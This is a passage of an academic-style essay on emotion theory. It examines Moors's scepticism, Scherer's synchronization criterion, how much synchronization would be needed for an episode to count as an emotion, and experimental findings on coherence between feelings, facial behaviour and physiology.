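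Moors says only that air is not an adequate category in chemistry, but meteorologists use it successfully. She also mentions weeds and pets, categories that depend partly on what people want from plants and animals but can still be useful to those who study domestication. Emotion might likewise be a useful category in psychotherapy, for example, without being one in a theory of mental mechanisms.

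Moors counts a common function among the deep similarities that can make a category fruitful, so function is another possibility. The eyes of insects and people are built very differently, but both are for seeing. In *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*, Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby (2017) take an engineering approach to function from evolutionary psychology and accept a universalism about emotions that Moors rejects. If fear is for avoiding danger, it could be a single thing even if its components varied widely. A sceptic can answer that looking both ways before crossing a road is also for avoiding danger and needn't involve fear. So a functional theory has to identify a narrower function that only fear has.

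Moors and Russell are also sceptical about particular emotions such as fear and anger. Moors compares the names of emotions to those of colours. A physicist can sort colours into red, green and blue, but placing them along continuous dimensions is more informative. Eickers, Loaiza and Prinz replied to her in the same journal issue with *Embodiment, Context-Sensitivity, and Discrete Emotions* (2017). As the title indicates, their reply discusses the body and the effects of context together with the separate emotions that she doubts.

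Prinz's theory suggests how the three might fit together. He takes fear to be a perception of bodily changes that represents danger, and he allows that one emotion may correspond to several bodily patterns. The body could then respond differently to a car and to a bear, and both cases could still be fear because both represent danger. Moors could answer that the content of a representation isn't a deep enough feature to base a scientific category on, as she says when discussing whether episodes form a category because people label them "emotional". Prinz needs it to be deep enough, and evidence that components vary wouldn't settle whether it is.

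*Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined: Why Emotions Are Not Goal-Directed Cycles* (2026) describes her aim as showing that, once researchers understand emotional behaviour as the pursuit of highly valued goals, they do not need the concept of emotion to explain anything else worth explaining about behaviour. One can also accept most of her account of behaviour but resist her conclusion. When the car appears, the cyclist detects a threat to a goal she cares about, and dealing with it takes priority. A vindicator might say that this is what fear is, and that Moors has explained fear without eliminating it, as chemists did with water. Moors would again point to the soap. Whether her answer works depends on whether important goals use the same mechanism as trivial ones, and she acknowledges that the goal-directed theory has not yet been thoroughly tested.

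### What people count as emotional

If we study emotional episodes instead of emotions, we no longer have to ask which part of the cyclist's episode is the fear, but we still have to decide which episodes are emotional and when they start and stop. Moors starts from the episodes that laypeople consider emotional. This is only a working definition, and she is prepared to find that these episodes don't form a unified category. But if laypeople judge whether an episode is emotional mainly by one component, this starting point isn't neutral between theories.

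Díaz, in *What do people think is an emotion?*, tested which features people use to judge whether someone has an emotion. Earlier researchers had mostly asked which features are typical of emotions, but a feature can be typical of a category without mattering much to what belongs in it. Most pens are plastic, for example, but a steel pen is still a pen. Díaz wrote short stories in which "you" step outside on the way to work and notice something in the street. In the version about fear, you see the situation as dangerous or as neither good nor bad, your body trembles or doesn't change, and you feel an urge to get away or no urge. Each participant read one of the eight combinations, for one of five emotions, and rated on a six-point scale whether "you" were afraid, angry, disgusted, sad or joyful.

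Among the 204 people whose answers he analysed, the evaluation accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the ratings, the bodily change for 7 per cent and the urge for 5 per cent. The urge made a clear difference only for fear. No combination had a significant effect beyond what its parts contributed. So people don't seem to require all three components, as they would if they followed a strict encompassing theory. With about 25 people per combination, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

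Díaz excluded another 99 participants for getting the facts of the story wrong. Among those who attributed an emotion after reading only about a bodily change, 13 of 19 also said that the story contained the evaluation, while among those who had read only about an evaluation, 6 of 22 said that it contained the bodily change. The difference for urges was similar. These participants seem to have thought that trembling and urges depend on an evaluation, which would explain why they assumed an evaluation more often than they assumed the other components. The numbers are small, but the full paper presents four studies, including a preregistered replication, and reaches the same conclusion.

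In earlier studies from 2021, Díaz asked people to do James's thought experiment, which is to imagine a strong emotion and then take away the feelings of bodily change. Most said the emotion would still be there, so the dissenters James dismissed may have been the majority.

These findings don't show that people equate emotions with evaluations, because the evaluation may guide their judgments as a cause of the emotion, like the sun in Reisenzein's sunburn analogy. The stories also never vary the feeling of fear separately from trembling and urges, so they can't test the theories of Reisenzein or LeDoux. When Panksepp asked participants directly, they mostly ranked feelings first, but Díaz doubts that such rankings reflect how people use emotion words.

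Still, the results matter for Moors's starting point. If people call an episode emotional mainly because someone in it sees something as good or bad, then most of the episodes they call emotional will include an evaluation. If researchers collect those episodes and find that evaluation is central to them, the finding will be partly a result of how they selected the episodes.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

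One way to test whether the dispute is verbal is to describe a case without the words "fear" and "emotion" and see whether any disagreement remains. Everyone can agree that the cyclist who brakes in alarm but feels nothing until she gets home had an urge and a racing heart on the road, but no feeling. A motivation theorist and a feeling theorist would then have nothing left to disagree about in her case, so that part of their dispute does look verbal.

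Other disagreements remain after the ban. Russell and Moors disagree about how strongly an evaluation affects an urge. Moors and the appraisal theorists disagree about whether someone who sees an escape route will first want to fight. Vindicators and sceptics disagree about whether the episodes people call emotional share a mechanism that other episodes lack.

The last of these also affects whether the first dispute is verbal. If all cases of fear share something deep that explains their other features, then a theorist who identifies fear with something else is mistaken, like people who thought whales were fish. Reisenzein treats his definition as a hypothesis and hopes for a discovery of this kind. If there is nothing of the sort to discover, theorists are choosing how to use a word. Calling the dispute verbal therefore takes the sceptics' side, because it assumes that cases of fear have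 no such feature in common.

Scherer argued in 2022 that the theories differ less than their supporters think. He thought nearly all major theorists accept that an emotion is an episode in response to something important, that its components keep affecting one another, that it includes bodily reactions, expressions and action tendencies, and that people are conscious of part of it and can name it. He blamed much of the remaining disagreement on terminology and on each school's focus on its favourite component.

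Scherer is probably right about much of this, but the agreement, which Moors also starts from, is about what happens in an emotional episode. It doesn't cover which part of the episode is the emotion or how strongly the components affect one another, and Scherer expects further debate about the direction of causation among them. Russell would accept all the components and still deny that anything special ties them together.

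Scherer proposes defining emotion by a cluster of features, with room for different subtypes. He points out that the components are nearly always active to some degree, so he distinguishes emotions by how far the components rise above their usual level. This would make emotions more like lemons than like water or air. Moors allows for such definitions and remarks that people can make lemonade without a strict definition of a lemon. Researchers need more from a category than cooks do, because they want to apply what they learn from one episode to others. A cluster definition will satisfy them only if its features tend to rise together.

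## How much synchronization is enough

The features of an emotion can be tightly or loosely coordinated. When a man's friend is ten minutes late, he may glance at the clock, shift in his seat and feel slightly worried, while his heart speeds up by a beat or two a minute. These changes are somewhat coordinated, but much less so than the cyclist's when the car swings out. Anyone who thinks that an emotion requires synchronization has to say how much is enough.

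Scherer raised this question in 2005 while discussing how many emotions there are. In principle, he thought, researchers could count them by collecting many episodes, keeping the synchronized ones, and seeing how many distinct patterns remained. He called synchronization a "necessary criterion" for this count. But he wrote that nobody could carry it out, because researchers can't observe or measure enough episodes and because there are conceptual problems, such as finding a "criterion for a sufficient level" of synchronization.

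Unless a minimum level is specified, the claim that emotion requires synchronization excludes nobody, since even a person in a dreamless sleep has some. The claim is also hard to test without one. If researchers found people who were plainly sad but whose emotion components were only loosely linked, this might show that sadness doesn't need synchronization, or only that it needs less than they had assumed.

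Scherer's table rates affective states by synchronization but doesn't give the level at which a state counts as an emotion. If awe at a piece of music is to count and a gloomy mood is not, the threshold must lie between "low" and "medium to high". That is a wide gap, and the ratings have no units. They also describe typical cases of each kind of state, whereas a threshold has to sort individual episodes. Scherer points out that "irritable" can describe a person's character, a mood or a momentary emotion. Someone who has been irritable all morning may have a minute that could be either a mood or an emotion, and the ratings don't help decide which.

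Scherer's later publications describe the required amount of synchronization but don't set a threshold. *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines* treats synchronization as one of several respects in which affective states differ widely. In 2013 he required a "high degree" of coordination, and in 2015 he told Scarantino that researchers still lacked the statistical tools to set a threshold. In 2022 he proposed looking at how far the components rise above their usual level, but he didn't specify how large the rise should be.

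### The critical level for conscious feeling

Grandjean and colleagues come closest to proposing a threshold in this work. They suggest that people become conscious of an emotional reaction particularly when the synchronization of its components reaches "a critical level and duration".

This is a threshold for conscious feeling, not for emotion, and a person can have an emotion without consciously feeling it. If Scherer also used the critical level as his threshold for emotion, he would have to say that the cyclist who feels nothing until she gets home wasn't afraid on the road. He would also lose much of the difference between emotion and feeling that he accuses James of overlooking.

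Grandjean and colleagues don't give a value for the critical level, and their reasoning suggests it would vary. If feeling becomes conscious when automatic control is no longer enough, the level depends on how much a person can control automatically. An experienced bicycle courier might handle a near miss that would overwhelm a beginner, and the same courier might do worse at the end of a long shift.

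Reaching the critical level is also not enough for a conscious feeling. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005) described consciousness as emerging from the way synchronized responses combine into a feeling. In 2008 they added that groups of neurons must also fire in rhythm with one another. For instance, neurons within the insula might synchronize to form a stable representation of the body's state. The insula might then synchronize with areas at the front of the brain, so that the representation could enter working memory. The researchers expect fast rhythms within a region and slower ones between distant regions.

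Synchronization among neurons, which means that they fire in rhythm, is different from synchronization among the components of an emotion, such as heart rate, facial expression and the urge to act, which means that they change together. Neurons may also fire in rhythm when someone is just looking at a chair.

Grandjean and colleagues describe an experiment by Dan Glauser and Scherer that bears on the neural requirement. Participants looked at pictures chosen to provoke emotional reactions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The fast brain rhythms known as beta and gamma differed between the times when participants reported a feeling and the times when they didn't, and the gamma differences were mostly at the front of the brain. This is some evidence that felt and unfelt reactions differ in their neural rhythms. But a comparison of brain rhythms can't show how closely changes in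 the heart, face and urges have to be synchronized before a person feels anything.

### What a threshold has to fix

To decide whether the cyclist's two seconds count as an emotion, a researcher needs a threshold that specifies how many components must be linked, how strongly, for how long, with how much delay, and relative to what baseline.

Scherer's phrase "all or most" suggests at least three of the five components, while any two are enough under Clore and Ortony's rule. Which components they are may also matter. If appraisal has to be among them, as the case of the training climb suggested, an urge, a racing heart and a grimace wouldn't be enough, however closely they moved together.

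Researchers often express the strength of the link between two components as a correlation, a number between –1 and 1. At 1, the two rise and fall in exact proportion, while at 0, neither rises or falls consistently with the other. A negative correlation can also be a sign of coordination. When a frightened person freezes, he moves less as his sense of danger grows. If researchers counted only positive correlations, they would treat his fear as poorly synchronized.

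Synchronization is hard to measure in short emotions because a correlation can't be calculated for a single instant. If the cyclist's heart is beating 120 times a minute, two seconds of fright provide only four heartbeats. Four measurements are far too few, because even two unrelated components whose values follow a bell curve have a one in five chance of correlating above 0.6. A full minute provides 120 heartbeats but mixes the two seconds of fright with 58 seconds of something else. A rule that requires reliable evidence of synchronization may therefore miss the shortest emotions, and Scherer expects emotions to be short.

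The components also change at different speeds, so a researcher usually has to compare the cyclist's judgment at one moment with her heart rate a little later. If he doesn't know how much later, he might try every delay from five seconds in one direction to five seconds in the other, in half-second steps. That gives him 21 correlations for each pair of components, or 210 for all ten pairs. If he keeps only the highest for each pair, even unrelated components will look linked. He can avoid this by choosing the delays beforehand, which requires a theory of how fast each component responds. Or he can require a stronger correlation to account for the number of delays he tried.

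The baseline matters because Scherer thinks of an emotion as a change from relative independence to coordination. A pianist's breathing, movements and attention may be closely linked whenever she plays, so high synchronization during a concert needn't mean that she is having an emotion. The minute before is a poor baseline for a long emotion. A passenger who is terrified throughout a six-hour flight was just as terrified a minute ago, so the comparison would show no change. An ordinary afternoon is a better baseline for him, although the difference will then also include the effects of sitting still, drinking coffee and breathing cabin air.

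Researchers can study synchronization without settling how much of it makes an emotion. *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, for instance, describes two independent ways of estimating when players' emotion components synchronized, but neither determines how much synchronization is enough.

### Two invented episodes

The choice of rule can matter even if researchers agree about every measurement. Suppose a researcher measures five components in two episodes and calculates the correlation for each of the ten pairs in each episode.

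In episode A, the cyclist brakes in alarm with a blank face and no feeling. Each pair among her judgment, urge and heart rate correlates at 0.8, but the other seven pairs of components correlate at only 0.1. In episode B, she rides nervously through heavy traffic, and every pair of the five components correlates at 0.4.

The mean correlation in episode A is (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.1) ÷ 10, or 0.31. In episode B it is 0.40.

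| Rule | Is episode A an emotion? | Is episode B an emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the components must all be linked to one another at 0.6 or more | Yes | No |
| The mean of all ten correlations must be at least 0.35 | No | Yes |

Both rules are reasonable readings of Scherer. The majority rule fits his definition, which requires synchronized changes in "all or most" of the subsystems. The rule about the mean fits his remark that emotion consists of the coordination of "all of these systems". Better instruments wouldn't help us choose between the rules, because both are applied to the same measurements.

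Adjusting the numbers doesn't remove the conflict either. If the required mean drops to 0.30, both episodes pass that rule, but episode B still fails the majority rule. If the majority rule requires only links of 0.4, both episodes pass it, but so do a great many others. The rules disagree because one tests for a tightly linked group and the other for coordination throughout the organism.

The result also depends on which components the researcher measures. Scherer wrote in 2005 that nobody had measured all five comprehensively and that doing so was unlikely to become routine soon. Suppose a laboratory can record only three. In episode A, the mean will be 0.8 if it records the judgment, the urge and the heart rate, but 0.1 if it records the heart rate, the face and the feeling. Two laboratories could then study the same episode and disagree about whether it was an emotion. In episode B, both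 would get 0.4 whichever three they recorded.

### Choosing a cut-off

One response to the problem is to choose a rule and a numerical threshold. In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors thinks this is the only way to draw a sharp line between emotional episodes and others. Synchronization comes in degrees, like the importance of a goal or the urgency of an action tendency, so by itself it can only rank episodes as more or less emotional. A threshold would divide them into two classes, but she writes that empirical tests can't fully decide which threshold to choose.

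Conventions of this kind are common and useful. Doctors need a line between normal and high blood pressure even though blood pressure varies continuously. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for the upper reading from 140 to 130, which reclassified millions of people as having high blood pressure. They had evidence about the risk of strokes and heart attacks at different pressures. Evidence like this can help people choose a conventional threshold, but it doesn't determine exactly where the threshold must be.

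Emotion researchers could choose their threshold the same way. If episodes above a mean of 0.35 were much better remembered, or much harder to interrupt, that would be a good reason to set the threshold there. But people who study memory might then want a different threshold from people who study self-control. Emotion researchers have no single aim that they all share, as doctors do in trying to prevent illness.

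A shared cut-off would make studies easier to compare, and fixing it before collecting data would make Scherer's necessary criterion testable. The cut-off could not show that the cyclist was afraid in episode A. If researchers chose the majority rule for convenience, they could report that the episode met their criterion, but a feeling theorist would have no reason to change her mind. The number of emotions, which Scherer hoped in principle to count, would also depend partly on the cut-off researchers chose.

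Moors also notes that to test whether appraisal causes the other components of emotional episodes, researchers have to know which components are emotional, and they have no agreed standard for deciding. If a critic found a racing heart that no appraisal had caused, a defender of the theory could reply that it wasn't part of an emotion. An agreed cut-off would at least stop theorists from deciding this after seeing the results.

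### More and less emotional

One could accept the ranking without choosing a cut-off. Nobody would then have to say whether a man waiting for a late friend is having an emotion. His episode would be slightly emotional, and the cyclist's much more so. This fits both Scherer's ratings and Moors's view of what such criteria can show.

The adjective "emotional" allows for degrees more easily than the noun "emotion" does. A conversation can be more or less emotional, but a mild fear isn't partly a fear, just as a small dog isn't partly a dog. Someone who identifies an emotion with synchronization therefore has to explain what it would mean for an episode to be 40 per cent of an emotion. This is less of a problem for Moors, who wants to study emotional episodes and doesn't mind if the theory no longer includes emotions.

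The ranking also depends on how the links are combined. By the mean correlation, episode B is more synchronized than episode A, at 0.40 against 0.31. But statisticians often square a correlation, because the square is the share of the variation in one thing that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.64, while 0.4 becomes only 0.16. By the mean of the squares, episode A is more synchronized, at about 0.20 against 0.16. A third common method measures how much of the variation in all five components a single underlying pattern could account for. By this measure the two episodes are practically equal, at 53 and 52 per cent.

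So even without a cut-off, we still need a rule for comparing episodes. Some comparisons give the same result by all three methods. For example, an episode in which every pair correlates at 0.7 is more synchronized than either A or B. But when one episode has a few strong links and another has many weak ones, we can't say which is more synchronized until we decide which kind of synchronization matters.

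Scherer also faces a particular problem, because his 1993 definition seemed to settle when the cyclist's fear stopped. If synchronization only increases and decreases, her fear fades gradually, like her racing heart, and the theory no longer gives it a definite end.

### A jump in the dynamics

However, synchronization might not increase smoothly. If the components of an emotion synchronize suddenly once the links between them are strong enough, researchers could discover the threshold rather than choose it, just as they can measure the temperature at which water boils.

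Scherer recommended in 2009 modeling emotions as nonlinear dynamic systems, in which a small change in one part can have a disproportionate effect on the whole. Lewis (2005) divides an emotional state into three phases that would suit this kind of disproportionate change: a trigger, self-amplification, and stabilization. *The Emergence of Emotion* suggests that fear could be an attractor that all or most people discover for themselves as they meet threats and learn to escape them.

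An invented model shows how this might work. Suppose the cyclist's tension runs from 0 to 10. Tension makes her look for danger, and the danger she finds makes her tenser, but she also tends to calm down. Below 4, the calming is stronger and her tension falls back to 1. Above 4, the feedback is stronger and her tension climbs to 8. If a van passes too close and raises her tension to 3.9, she soon forgets it, but if it raises her tension to 4.1, she ends up badly frightened. The threshold comes from the balance between calming and feedback, not from convention.

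If real emotions work like this, few episodes should stay near the threshold for long, so researchers who measured many episodes would find two clusters, one well above the threshold and one well below it. But they might find the same thing even if there were no feedback, because most events in a day are trivial and a few are serious. A better test would be to increase a threat gradually, see whether synchronization jumps at some point, and then reduce the threat at the same rate. In the invented model, the cyclist's tension stays at 8 after the van has gone, until something brings it below 4, so synchronization should disappear at a lower level of threat than the one at which it appeared.

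Scherer says people need skill to regulate their emotions because bodily arousal is slow to respond, so emotions "cannot be turned on or off like an electric light". This is compatible with a jump, because a state can take hold quickly and fade slowly. But the slow response does mean that researchers shouldn't expect every component to jump at the same moment. If the cyclist's heart responded slowly, it might hide a jump that was obvious in her attention and urges.

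Of all the responses, this one would help Scherer's theory most. A jump might also help decide between the two rules in the invented example. If groups of three components synchronized suddenly while the mean correlation rose smoothly, the majority rule would track a real jump that the mean missed. But the argument so far is only that such jumps are possible, which is much weaker than evidence that they occur.

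Even a real jump wouldn't have to be the start of an emotion, since falling asleep is also a fairly sudden change from one stable state to another. And some emotions seem to build up without a jump, such as the slow dread of a patient who waits a week for test results. A theorist could deny that this dread is an emotion, but most people would sooner conclude that jumps aren't essential. The tipping point might also differ between people, or between fear and sadness. Researchers would then need a reason to treat the different thresholds as thresholds for the same thing.

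### Clear cases and a vague boundary

Perhaps it is unreasonable to demand a number. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Scherer could say that "emotion" works the same way. The near miss is clearly an emotion, a quiet evening with a crossword clearly isn't, and some episodes in between are unclear. He already describes everyday emotion concepts as fuzzy, and he turned to studying them when he gave up on counting emotions directly.

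Scherer can use "emotion" as a vague word, even though an opponent could try to derive a contradiction from the lack of an exact threshold. The opponent would argue that if an episode with a mean correlation of 0.70 is an emotion, so is one with 0.69, because such a small difference can't matter. Taking that step seventy times would make an episode with no synchronization at all an emotion. The same kind of argument can be made about baldness, and few people conclude from it that nobody is bald, even though philosophers disagree about exactly where such arguments go wrong.

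The two invented episodes are a different kind of problem. A man with thinning hair is a borderline case because he is near the middle of a single scale. Episode A is hard to classify because it easily passes the majority rule but another reasonable rule excludes it. So it is unclear which scale to use, as well as where to draw the line on it.

A theorist can allow for this by calling an episode clearly an emotion only if it passes every reasonable rule, and clearly not one only if it fails them all. An episode with all ten pairs at 0.7 passes both rules, and one with all ten at 0.1 fails both. Episodes A and B are then borderline, and the theorist can leave them undecided or choose a cut-off for a particular study as a convention. This seems the most sensible position until somebody finds a jump. But it makes the unfelt braking in episode A a borderline case, although motivation theorists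 think it is clearly fear and feeling theorists think it clearly isn't. Neither side will accept "undecided", because their disagreement isn't about the amount of synchronization.

The comparison with baldness is also limited because anyone can see that a clearly bald man has very little hair, whereas people don't identify clear cases of emotion by observing synchronization. They are sure that the cyclist was afraid of the car because they know what happened to her and how she reacted, and she says that she was afraid. They haven't measured how closely her heart followed her judgment. Scherer's definition predicts that such episodes will also turn out to be highly synchronized. Its vague boundary allows for many exceptions among intermediate cases, but the definition would be wrong if people who are plainly terrified usually had looser links between their components than people choosing a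 brand of soap.

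## How closely the components move together in experiments

Most of the evidence on synchronization comes from people watching films, because psychologists can't put people in danger to see how their hearts and faces respond. Researchers record several components at once and calculate how closely the components are related. They call this measured relation coherence and treat it as evidence of synchronization.

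*Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of these experiments. The experiments cover feeling, behaviour (mostly the face) and physiology (mostly the heart and sweat glands), but not appraisals or urges, so they test synchronization among at most three of Scherer's five components.

In a typical study, a viewer turns a dial to show how amused she is from second to second. Trained coders watch a recording of her face and turn a dial to show how amused she looks, or electrodes measure the activity of her frowning and smiling muscles. Other sensors record her heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when she sweats. After five minutes the researchers have 300 readings of each measure, and they correlate the measures in pairs. To allow for lags, they usually try every delay of up to ten seconds in either direction and keep the largest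 correlation, so the published figures are probably a little too high.

Turning a dial to report an emotion might itself disturb the emotion. In 2005 Iris Mauss and her colleagues compared people who used a dial with people who didn't, and found little or no difference in their facial expressions and bodily responses.

### Comparing people or following one person

Some researchers instead test whether people who are more amused than others also smile more. The relationship across people can be the opposite of the relationship within each person. Suppose three people rate their amusement from 0 to 10 at three moments in a comedy, and coders rate their smiles on the same scale.

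| Viewer | Amusement | Smiling | Average amusement | Average smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 8, 7 | 1, 3, 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben | 4, 6, 5 | 3, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2, 4, 3 | 5, 7, 6 | 3 | 6 |

All three smile more whenever the film amuses them more, so the correlation between amusement and smiling within each person is 1. But Ana reports the most amusement on average and smiles the least, and the correlation across the three people's averages is –1. Perhaps Ana tends to give high ratings and has a face that doesn't move much. These tendencies distort a comparison of Ana with Ben, but not of Ana with herself a minute earlier.

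The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. People who laugh easily might rate everything as funny, even if their laughter doesn't follow their amusement from moment to moment.

Studies that compare people have found links between feeling and behaviour that range from small and negative to large and positive. The links they have found between feeling and physiology are mostly weak or absent. Mauss and colleagues prefer studies that follow each person over time, because theories of emotion describe what happens within a person. Scherer's theory certainly does, and comparing the cyclist with another cyclist can't show whether her own components have started to work together.

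Even when a study follows one person, a film might change her amusement and her heart rate in parallel without either affecting the other. One way to check is to compare Ana's dial ratings with Ben's heart rate. If her ratings match his heart rate as well as they match her own, the film alone could explain the coherence. This check matters for Scherer's definition, which requires the changes to be interrelated, not just to share a cause.

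### Surprise, amusement and sadness

In 2000 Reisenzein, the feeling theorist, gave 35 German students a computerized quiz with 45 questions, some of which had surprising answers. The students rated how surprised they were, and coders counted the signs of surprise on their faces (raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth). Within each student, the ratings and the number of signs correlated at 0.46 on average. That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so how surprised the students looked must often have differed from how surprised they felt.

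Amusement shows more clearly in the face. When Willibald Ruch had 61 German women rate jokes and cartoons, the typical correlation between how funny a woman found them and how much she smiled was 0.71.

In Mauss's 2005 study, 59 female American students watched a film with an amusing scene, a sad scene and another amusing scene. They rated their amusement and sadness on the dial, and coders rated how amused and sad the students looked. The researchers combined four measures of the heart and blood vessels into one index and kept skin conductance separate. The table shows the average within-person correlations.

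| Link with the feeling of | Face and behaviour | Heart and blood vessels | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 0.74 | 0.00 | –0.39 |

The students' behaviour followed their feelings closely, but their heart activity hardly did, and not at all when they were sad. The negative figure means that they tended to sweat less as they grew sadder, which still counts as coherence. The movement involved in laughing might alone have raised skin conductance, but the links remained when the researchers took movement into account.

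Moors lists this study among those that found that the components of emotions do not move together. In the 2024 review, it provides some of the best evidence that they do. Both descriptions are partly right, because one concerns the heart and the other the face. The study is also evidence against the idea that an emotion synchronizes all its components equally.

In 2020 Casey Brown and colleagues examined how much coherence varies between people. They showed 63 American adults four film clips (amusing, disgusting, sad and disturbing), had them rate their feelings from negative to positive, and combined eight measures of the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands into one index. The average correlation between feeling and physiology was 0.37, and individual correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.60.

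Participants with higher coherence also reported greater well-being. Someone one standard deviation above average in coherence tended to be about 0.3 standard deviations above average in well-being. But the researchers measured both at the same time, so coherence might improve well-being, or the other way round. An earlier paper about the same 63 people reported that the meditators among them had the highest coherence, followed by the dancers and then everyone else. Years of meditation could have contributed to both coherence and well-being.

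### Why the sign matters

Brown's team used the size of each person's correlation and ignored whether it was positive or negative. This makes sense if one viewer's heart speeds up when he is amused and another's slows down. But because sizes can't cancel each other out, their average will be above zero even when the signals are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated signals follow a bell curve and change so slowly that a film clip provides only ten independent readings of each. The size of their correlation will average about 0.27, even if the researcher tries only one delay between them.

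Ignoring whether correlations are positive or negative can greatly raise their average. In a 2023 study from Japan, Saito and colleagues showed five film clips to 56 adults and compared how aroused the participants said they felt with their skin conductance. The average correlation for each clip was between –0.08 and 0.20 when the researchers kept the signs, and between 0.44 and 0.62 when they ignored them.

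Mauss and colleagues calculate that, in the American studies they reviewed, feeling has an average correlation of 0.49 with behaviour and 0.28 with physiology. They ignored the sign of each study's results when averaging. Three of the six physiology studies had already ignored the signs of individual participants' correlations. Those three average 0.38, and the other three average 0.17. This gap may have other causes, because the studies differ in other ways and two of the first three used the same 63 people, but 0.28 is probably too high.

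A correlation of this size is not negligible by the standards of psychology. When parents and teachers rate the same child's problems, their ratings often correlate at about 0.3 or less. Measurement noise also lowers any correlation. If the dial and the sensors each had a reliability of 0.7, where 1 is perfect, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.40, and an observed 0.49 to a true 0.70.

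### Emotional and neutral films

Scherer predicts that the components become more closely linked when an emotion begins. To test this, researchers need to compare emotional episodes with neutral ones, because a link above zero wouldn't by itself show an increase.

In 2023 Constantinou and colleagues showed 79 students in Cyprus two neutral, two unpleasant and two pleasant film clips. The table shows how closely the students' ratings of pleasantness were linked to four other measures.

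| Measure | Neutral | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frowning muscle | –0.10 | –0.47 | –0.24 |
| Smiling muscle | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Heart rate (signs ignored) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Skin conductance | –0.04 | –0.11 | –0.07 |

As Scherer would expect, the activity of both facial muscles followed the students' feelings more closely in the emotional clips. But heart rate was linked with feeling about as strongly when the film was supposed to cause no emotion, which suggests that much of the 0.30 came from ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative. Skin conductance was hardly linked to pleasantness in any of the clips.

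Scherer could reply that the neutral films weren't neutral. The Japanese participants rated a clip of abstract shapes about as unpleasant as a scene of a boy whose father has just died. Presumably the shapes bored them. If boredom is a mild emotion, the study compared two emotional films, and researchers may never find a film that causes no emotion. But abstract shapes can hardly matter as much to people as a death, so Scherer should still expect some difference between the films.

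### Synchronization in a video game

People watching a film can't do anything about what they see, so film studies reveal little about urges to act. In *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, Joana Leitão and her colleagues in Geneva tested the Component Process Model on 26 people playing a game in a brain scanner.

The players steered a figure through a maze to collect coins, and met one monster in each level. Touching a good monster won them 10 points, and touching a neutral one did nothing. A bad monster chased them faster than they could move and took 100 points from them. In half of the levels, players could switch on a power that raised the gain from a good monster to 100 points and cut the loss from a bad one to 10. The researchers could therefore vary two appraisals separately: whether an event helps the player's goals, and how much control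 the player has over it.

The researchers measured four components. They used the game's conditions to represent appraisal and players' behaviour to measure motivation, such as whether a monster caught them from behind as they fled or from the front as they approached it. They recorded facial muscle activity for expression. For physiology, they used breathing and skin conductance, because the heart recordings were too noisy for the main analysis. They asked players about their feelings only afterwards, using screenshots. Players mostly reported satisfaction with good monsters, boredom with neutral ones, and anxiety or frustration with bad ones.

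Leitão and colleagues measured synchronization in two ways. First, they used two rounds of the game to identify the pattern of brain activity that went with each component, then followed the four patterns through a third round. They counted the components as synchronized to the extent that the patterns rose and fell together, using an index that is 1 if the patterns are perfectly in step and about a quarter if they are unrelated. They then looked at which parts of the brain were most active in the 5 per cent of moments with the highest index values.

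The other method calculated synchronization without brain data. A computer model predicted the players' behaviour, expressions and bodily changes from one another and from the game's conditions, allowing for feedback and nonlinear effects. The researchers calculated how closely the model's outputs moved together in eight-second windows, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with this synchronization.

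Both methods identified some of the same brain areas, including the basal ganglia, which help to prepare actions; the right posterior insula, which receives information about the state of the body; and areas near the midline that are active when people think about themselves. The researchers think this supports the view that emotions prepare the body for action.

The strongest evidence is that the two methods agree. In the first method, the brain patterns for the four components partly overlap, so activity in a shared area could make several patterns rise at once and look like synchronization. This overlap can't explain the results of the second method, which didn't start from brain patterns.

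However, neither method can show that the players were having an emotion when their components were most synchronized. Every recording has a most synchronized 5 per cent, even if the person was only doing arithmetic. The players didn't report their feelings during the game, so nobody knows whether they felt more at those moments. The researchers acknowledge that future studies need to link synchronization to feelings. They also warn that the scanner is too slow to detect rapid feedback between components, that the study can't show what caused what, and that good and bad monsters differ in rewards as well as in how they affect the player's goals.

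### Four replies to weak coherence

Defenders of synchronization have several explanations for the weak links, and researchers have tested some of them.

A common reply is that laboratory emotions are too mild, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Brown's study, coherence was higher during the most intense clip than during the other three, and Mauss found in 2005 that people who were more amused tended to show more coherence. Three other studies, including Reisenzein's, found no effect of intensity. The clearest problem for the reply is a 2023 study by Felicia Zerwas and colleagues, in which 160 women watched a film and gave a stressful speech. The correlation between feeling and behaviour was 0.49 during the film and 0.17 during the speech. For skin conductance, it fell from 0.41 to –0.01.

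If stronger emotions were always more coherent, we would expect the opposite result, assuming the speech was at least as upsetting as the film. But people giving a speech also have to move their faces to talk, and they may try to hide their nerves, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of intensity. None of these experiments involved anything like terror, either. Everyday life provides stronger emotions, but the data are harder to interpret. One team followed 25 adults for four weeks and found that their heart rate and skin conductance rose with their reported arousal. But the team measured arousal by asking people how awake and active they felt, which could also rise when someone climbs the stairs.

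Another reply is that people regulate their emotions, for example by keeping a straight face. Dan-Glauser and Gross tested this in two experiments with 37 women each. Participants who tried to suppress their reactions to pictures showed less coherence, whereas those who tried to accept their feelings showed as much as usual. Butler and colleagues found a similar effect of suppression when 186 women discussed an upsetting film with a stranger, but a study of 120 adults watching a sad film found none. Regulation therefore sometimes weakens coherence, but it less clearly explains the weak links in people who were not told to regulate their emotions. In a study of 279 adults, those who habitually suppressed their emotions had less coherence between negative feelings and heart rate, but habitual suppression accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

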